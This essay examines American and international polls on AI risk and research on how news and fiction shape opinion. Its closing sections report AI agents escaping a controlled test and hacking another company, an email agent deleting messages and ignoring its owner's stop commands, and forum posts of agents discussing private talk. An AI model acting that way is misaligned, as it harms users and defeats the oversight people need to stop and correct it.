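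Accurate headlines can still mislead when different results share the same percentage. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, produced two more results of 73%. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same percentage thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. All three results appeared within about ten days, but only Quinnipiac's 73% was about human survival.

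### What the polls have in common

All four polls found that Americans lean towards caution. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause and 31% supported continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until the systems' safety can be evaluated. CBS found that people wanted to slow development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

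The share who want a halt depends heavily on the other options offered. Politico's respondents could choose a pause, continued development or "don't know", which The Blaze reports 22% chose. Some of the 48% who chose a pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. Quinnipiac did offer a slowdown, and 30% chose a halt, which was also temporary. So "half of Americans want to pause AI" and "Americans want to slow AI, not stop it" may describe the same people.

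Support for safeguards is higher and less sensitive to these choices. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" has positive connotations, and hardly anyone objects to safety when it appears to have no drawbacks. Better evidence is that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. The Reuters/Ipsos question included a greater drawback, falling behind other countries, and 73% still chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead.

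AP-NORC's respondents rated each aim separately and could have called them all important. About 8 in 10 gave one of the top two ratings to human control of AI and to protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the result for human control as a habit of agreeing. The Los Angeles Times story says Americans want the government to "prioritize" human control, which is a little too strong, since respondents could rate several aims equally highly. A ranking can look quite different, as AI's low place among political issues shows.

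As with support for regulation, wanting human control doesn't show that someone expects to lose it. AP-NORC's 8 in 10 could include people who think a takeover is almost inevitable and people who think it is absurd but see no harm in precautions.

### When two polls match or differ

The gap between Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% has too many possible causes to be good evidence about wording. Luck is an unlikely one, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points if we treat both polls as probability samples. But Politico asked about the risk of humanity's destruction, while Quinnipiac asked about concern over a threat to its survival. Politico's respondents answered online, and Quinnipiac's probably spoke to an interviewer. The second poll began nine days after the first ended, when AI was often in the news. The earlier questions in each survey also differed.

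People who gave no answer could account for the whole gap. About 15% of Politico's respondents fall outside the published categories, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave a view, the figure is 74% in both polls (63 ÷ 85 and 73 ÷ 98). The wording could still have made a difference even though the totals match, as with YouGov's two polls of April 2023.

A close match can be just as misleading. AP-NORC's 64% for "too fast" looks like a repeat of Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, which gives 63% for February 2026. The other answers were quite different:

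| AI is developing ... | Pew Research Center, February | AP-NORC, published October |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not in the published results |

The Pew and AP-NORC headline figures are nearly identical, but among people who chose one of the three speeds, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Opinion may have softened in the months between the polls, or many people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have chosen "about right" when they had to choose. The Politico and Quinnipiac headline figures differ by 10 points, but that difference disappears in another calculation.

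A survey experiment could settle the question about wording. Public First could have asked a random half of its 2,064 respondents Quinnipiac's question on the same days, and recorded unsure respondents the same way in both halves. The margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about 4.3 points before weighting, small enough to detect a 10-point effect. Finding out whether "destroy humanity" or "risk" was responsible would require changing one at a time, with more groups and a larger sample.

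Surveys by different pollsters have repeatedly found more people who want AI to slow down than people who want it to speed up, and a quirk of one question or one panel can't easily explain that. Comparing pollsters therefore gives good reason to trust the general result, but it can't show how many points any particular word adds.

### Do the results apply outside the United States?

All four polls sampled only Americans, and the evidence from other countries is older and mostly about other questions. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG, published in February 2023 and cited by Axios, 71% of people across 17 countries already thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI varied far more than support for regulation, from 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States to 70% in India and 86% in China. A demand for government control of AI might therefore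 mean something different in India or China than in the United States.

Expectations of losing control may also differ between countries. In the Swedish survey of 2024, 34% said that AI would lead to superintelligent machines that humans can't control. About a year later, 63% of Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The Swedish researchers used a random sample and a different answer format, so the lower figure doesn't prove that Swedes are calmer. Still, the gap is a good reason not to report an American percentage as the view of "the public" or "people" in general. Support for some kind of regulation probably extends to many other countries, but the 63% and 73% shouldn't be used as estimates for any of them.

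### A checklist for the next poll

1. Find the full question and every answer option before relying on a news story. If only a paraphrase is available, treat small differences in wording as unknown.
2. Write down the event and what people had to say about it. "Worried that AI might harm people" and "expects AI to end humanity" differ in both.
3. Split the headline figure into its answer categories, then see how it changes if the cut is one category higher or lower.
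4. Add up the published shares. If they fall short of 100%, look for the people who didn't know. If they reach 100%, check whether anyone was allowed to say so.
5. Check who answered, when and how, and who paid for the poll. Recalculate the margin of error to see whether it includes weighting.
6. If people had to choose between two worries, don't treat the losing share as the number who have that worry.
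7. Before comparing the result with another poll, list everything that differs between them. If the list has more than one item, don't credit the gap to the wording.

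## Telling whether news or fiction moved the answer

In his article on the Politico poll, Landymore wrote that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. He was also explaining where people got the idea, which goes beyond the poll. About three in four American voters already thought in July 2023 that AI could eventually threaten the human race, long before the warnings of 2026. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Landymore may still be right, since people can distrust a company and believe it when it calls its own product dangerous. But nobody asked the respondents where their view came from, and many of them might not have known.

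To show that a story changed people's answers, a researcher has to estimate what they would have said without it. That means comparing them with similar people who didn't see the story, or asking the same question before and after it appeared.

### Four routes from a story to an answer

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage affects which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw coined the term after studying the 1968 US presidential election in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked 100 undecided voters about the main issues and measured how much attention the local news gave to each one. The voters' ranking matched the news ranking almost perfectly. This doesn't show that coverage shaped the voters' views, since editors also cover what their readers care about. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar and colleagues addressed this problem by editing television newscasts.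 People who watched a week of newscasts with added stories about weak US defences ranked defence higher among the country's problems afterwards.

Emphasis framing affects what people weigh when they judge an issue. One accurate article about AI in hospitals can dwell on faster diagnoses, and another on wrong ones. Their readers also learn different facts, which does not happen in the framing effects described earlier.

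The third route is ease of recall. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In the 1970s Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two American newspapers. Murders and accidents got far more space than diseases that killed many more people, and the public's guesses about death tolls erred in the same direction.

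Cultivation is much slower. George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on the screen, and so expect things such as more violence. His evidence came from comparing heavy and light viewers. When Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald accounted for neighbourhood crime in 1979, the link between television and fear largely disappeared. Some heavy viewers were apparently afraid because they lived in dangerous places.

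The four theories make different predictions. Suppose that a story about escaped AI agents fills the news for a month:

| Route | What should happen | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | More people name AI as a top issue, whether or not they expect a takeover | The same open question about top issues, before and after |
| Emphasis framing | Readers of alarming articles become gloomier than readers of hopeful ones | An experiment with two articles on the same subject |
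| Ease of recall | Estimates of the risk jump, then sink as people forget the story | Repeated polls over the following months |
| Cultivation | Very little happens in a month | Surveys that follow viewers and non-viewers of AI fiction for years |

### Counting stories and comparing audiences

Researchers can check whether news about AI was alarming through content analysis, which means sorting a sample of stories according to written rules. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that five major American newspapers discussed the benefits of AI more than the risks between 2008 and 2019. A later analysis of American and international coverage of generative AI found most articles neutral or positive. British headlines from the first half of 2023 varied between great promise and serious danger. So years of uniformly gloomy newspaper coverage can't explain why some people were already frightened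 in 2023, though none of these studies covers the summer of 2026. Content analysis also can't show what anyone read, or whether they believed it.

Comparisons between audiences are easy to misread, even though they seem more direct. In the follow-up poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using AI may have made people realise how capable it was, or people who follow technology news may be more likely both to try chatbots and to read warnings about them.

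The same pattern appeared in late 2024. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Yet in Annenberg's survey of summer 2026, heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact on the country. The questions were about different things, and the kind of person who uses AI had probably changed by then. Still, the later result is a reason not to treat the 2023 figures as proof that familiarity with AI makes people fear it.

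### Experiments with news

In the simplest kind of experiment, people read one sentence before answering. In 2021 James Bingaman and colleagues told some respondents that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and told others that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the first message, 55% after the second, and 58% among people who read neither. The warning lowered support by only about three points, but most people have heard similar warnings before.

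A larger American experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described how it would make them worse. A control group read only a one-line definition of AI, which everyone else had read too. People then answered on seven-point scales, and these were the differences from the control group:

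| Measure | After the hopeful article | After the alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |

The alarming article appears to be at least twice as powerful as the hopeful one. But the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article, so nobody in it was removed for this reason. That left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read the hopeful article and 877 who had read the alarming one. If people who took the time to read were already a little more pessimistic about AI than everyone else, both results would shift downwards. If that shift were 0.2 points on the first measure, the true effects would be +0.60 and −0.60, and the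 alarming article would be no more powerful than the hopeful one.

Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, because the researchers applied the 30-second rule to both groups. The groups differed by 1.2 points on the first measure, a large effect for one short article. But people answered straight after reading, so we can't tell whether the effect lasted until the next day. The researchers also didn't ask about a takeover.

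In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm that AI does now, as some critics claim. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, which was already considerably higher. So a run of extinction headlines could plausibly raise the concern people report when YouGov asks about the human race, without changing their answers about privacy or jobs.

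A definition can affect what people picture. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, asked 250 people about AI before and after they read one of five short definitions. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the best definitions, which described AI as a way of finding patterns in data, made people focus less on AI as a sentient being. The institute concluded that seeing a definition is enough to improve people's understanding, but everyone in the test saw one, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same nine questions twice.

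The institute's main experiments, which involved 7,867 adults, did include people who read no message. But the messages were mostly about bias, and although the results were published in May 2026, the interviews took place between July 2022 and March 2023, when many Americans had never used a chatbot.

Like a news story, a questionnaire can change how worried people are about AI. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychology studies, asked people how concerned they were about AI before and after showing them 16 possible worries. Any pollster can easily do the same to check whether a survey is frightening its respondents.

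### Films and series

There is much less experimental evidence about fiction. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have influenced them, or people who already disliked the idea of killer robots may enjoy frightening films about them. Random assignment would show the effect of a single film, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to watch such films for decades.

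A climate film gives some idea of how far fiction might move a national poll. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before and after the 2004 release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which the northern hemisphere freezes within days. People who had seen the film were more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't, but only about a tenth of adults had seen it, and he found no noticeable shift in the country as a whole. If a film raises concern by 10 points among a tenth of the population, the national figure rises by one point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

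To test whether a television series about AI changes people's answers, a researcher could show a random half of the participants an episode in which AI takes over and the other half an equally tense episode about something else, then ask both groups about AI. The second episode is needed because any thriller may make people anxious about everything for an hour. The researcher should ask about AI again a month later, in a survey that doesn't mention television.

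That experiment would still measure only the effect of one more story, not cultivation, because nearly everyone in both groups will have grown up with *The Terminator* or something like it. If it found no effect, that could mean fiction doesn't change people's expectations, or that it had already shaped them years ago.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing him out and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), reports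 on the 89 people whose two sets of answers they could match.

The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. But people answered by choosing one of seven bands, such as 40–60%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

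People who said they had known little about the subject changed most:

| Knowledge before the talk | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that an argument has the greatest effect on people who haven't heard it before, but Kestin and Soares only asked about prior knowledge after the talk. Someone who had just changed their mind might well think they had known nothing about the subject before and tick "a little". Asking before the talk would have avoided this. The result for experts is based on two people.

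The survey had no control group. Over a longer period, other news could explain the change, but that is unlikely within an hour. A control group would mainly have shown how much answers rise when people answer a second time or feel they should be polite to the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and say that anonymous answers reduce it without removing it. Surveying a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only after it would partly address these problems. Nobody would then compare their second answer with their first, although the second group might still want to please Soares.

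The bigger limitation is that the people who came were already worried about AI. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument raised some attendees' answers that evening. It can't show how many attendees still gave the higher answer months later, or what the same hour would do to a random sample of Americans, most of whom would never have gone.

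### The summer of 2026

Several events between July and September 2026 could have changed people's minds. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of those calls, according to The Straits Times.

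The release of a major news story or work of fiction about AI looks like a natural experiment, because it changes what the public is exposed to in a way researchers can't. To use it, we need questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the release. Such questions are hard to find, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare.

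| Question | Before | Latest | Is the latest after July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Yes, and so is the August figure |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Probably not |
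| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives (2023) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (2026) | Yes |

Quinnipiac has the cleanest comparison. Its margins of error were 3.3 points in March and 3.5 in September, so the margin for the difference is

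$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.8$$

The drop from 55% to 53% is well within the margin of error. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large rise is unlikely. Among people who gave an opinion, the share also changed little, from 62% in March to 61% in September.

The big change in this series came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar rise of 8 points between 2025 and 2026. Gallup usually runs this survey in the spring, and if it did so again, both rises came before OpenAI's agents escaped. (The levels differ because Gallup also offers the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.) A commentator who had only the Quinnipiac figures for April 2025 and September 2026 would probably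 have attributed the rise to that summer's events.

The Reuters/Ipsos figure did rise 3 points, to its highest since the series began in March. But with 1,277 people interviewed in September and a similar number in August, the margin of error for the difference would be nearly 4 points even before weighting, so the rise could be due to chance. The comparison also spans only the September warnings, because the August interviews took place after the news of the escape.

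Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) doesn't cover July, because Pew finished interviewing on 28 June. In Pew's surveys, the overall share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. If the news caused these changes, it affected the two age groups in opposite ways. Worry about jobs may explain the rise among young people, since the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

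Pew's total had jumped once before, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and millions of people tried chatbots in the same months that they read about them, so a yearly poll can't separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of reading about them.

### Why liberals moved and conservatives didn't

Of the five series, only YouGov's is about extinction, and it has by far the largest change, a 19-point rise among liberals. Even if YouGov had interviewed only 250 liberals each time, the margin of error for the difference would be less than 9 points before weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

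The timing is less certain. YouGov first asked the question in April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause, when AI was already in the news. Concern among all adults then fell from 46% to 43% by November and 36% by the end of 2024, if we include the survey that MarketingProfs describes, which used the same wording. By June 2025 it was back at 43%. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 misses this fall and the part of the recovery that came a year before the events of 2026.

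Politics probably accounts for some of the gap. Donald Trump favours fast development, and people often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they like or dislike. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in mid-September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. But conservatives haven't heard only reassurance. Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has called for federal action on AI, as has Bernie Sanders on the left. Liberals and conservatives also get their news from different places. To find out whether exposure or party loyalty matters more, a pollster would have to give both groups the same story, with and without a politician's name attached.

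Different questions could also explain why this series rose while Quinnipiac's didn't. Someone who reads that AI agents broke into a company's servers learns something about whether people can control AI, but little about whether it will make daily life worse. That reader could reasonably become more worried about humanity and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March.

In Britain, where loyalty to American parties should matter less, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry after a week of warnings in September. That fits the idea that the news had some effect. British and American polls ask different questions, so the direction of the change matters more here than its size.

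The news may have had most effect on which issues people consider important (agenda-setting), but none of these series measures that. In early summer, 6% of American voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing that poll for The Argument, worried that it would take a crisis to change this. Asking the same question again in the autumn would show whether the escape of OpenAI's agents was a big enough crisis to do so.

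The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best chance of measuring individual change, because it had interviewed mostly the same people twice by early summer, before most of these events. A third interview would show who changed their mind. Annenberg could then check whether people who followed the news changed more than people who didn't, and whether the followers' views were already moving in the same direction between the first two interviews.

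### The agents' forum and the deleted inbox

Polls measure how people respond to a story, but it also matters whether the story was true. In January 2026 a free program called OpenClaw became popular. It lets an AI model work with its owner's files, email and calendar, often on instructions sent from a phone. At the end of the month the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where AI agents were supposed to talk to each other while people only watched. People soon shared screenshots of agents founding a religion and discussing how to talk in private. Anyone who shared Ella's fear that all our devices will turn on us together could have taken these screenshots as a sign that it was starting to happen.

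The security company Wiz then found that the forum's database was open to outsiders. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and Moltbook couldn't check whether a post came from an AI or from a person pretending to be one. Owners could also tell their agents what to post. Some of the strange conversations probably came from language models, but a model trained on a lot of science fiction can write like a robot in a story without planning anything. Wiz demonstrated a more ordinary danger, closer to Carol's worry about criminals. An intruder could have used the exposed passwords to impersonate any agent on the site.

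A more ordinary story was more credible. In February Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails and ignored messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to her computer to shut it down. This is her own account, but it describes a known weakness of such agents, and she had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. It is almost exactly what Dev expects to happen, though it wasn't strictly a takeover because she regained control within minutes.

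People who followed both stories to the end should have become more worried about agents exceeding their instructions, but not much more worried about a machine uprising. Many others will have seen only the screenshots and may have reacted differently.

### Fear or information

Some critics think that news coverage creates the fear it reports, and the experiments give them some support. Readers of an alarming article became more pessimistic about AI although nothing in the world had changed. The Moltbook screenshots also frightened people with conversations that may not have been what they seemed. News outlets also favor failures, such as an agent breaking out of a test, over the thousands of tests in which nothing happens.

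The opposite view is that people are responding sensibly to real events. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and anyone who had thought this impossible should change their estimate. The 2026 polls mostly support this view, or at least show no sign of panic. After a summer of escaped agents and warnings of extinction, Americans were no more likely than in March to expect AI to harm their daily lives.

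A single story can move someone's answer both as evidence and through repetition. Suppose a woman gives AI takeover a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then reads about an AI escape of a kind she thinks is twice as likely if the world is heading for a takeover as if it isn't. Her odds should double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she sees the story on five sites and treats each one as fresh evidence, she will double her odds five times, to 32 to 9, or about 78%. Only the first doubling is justified, because all five sites are reporting the same event.

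To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign people to read an accurate report of one incident, three differently worded reports of the same incident, or a story about something else. People who respond only to information should give about the same answer after three reports as after one. A fourth group could read the early Moltbook stories and then what Wiz found. If they respond only to information, their answers about an uprising should be close to those of people who had never heard of Moltbook.
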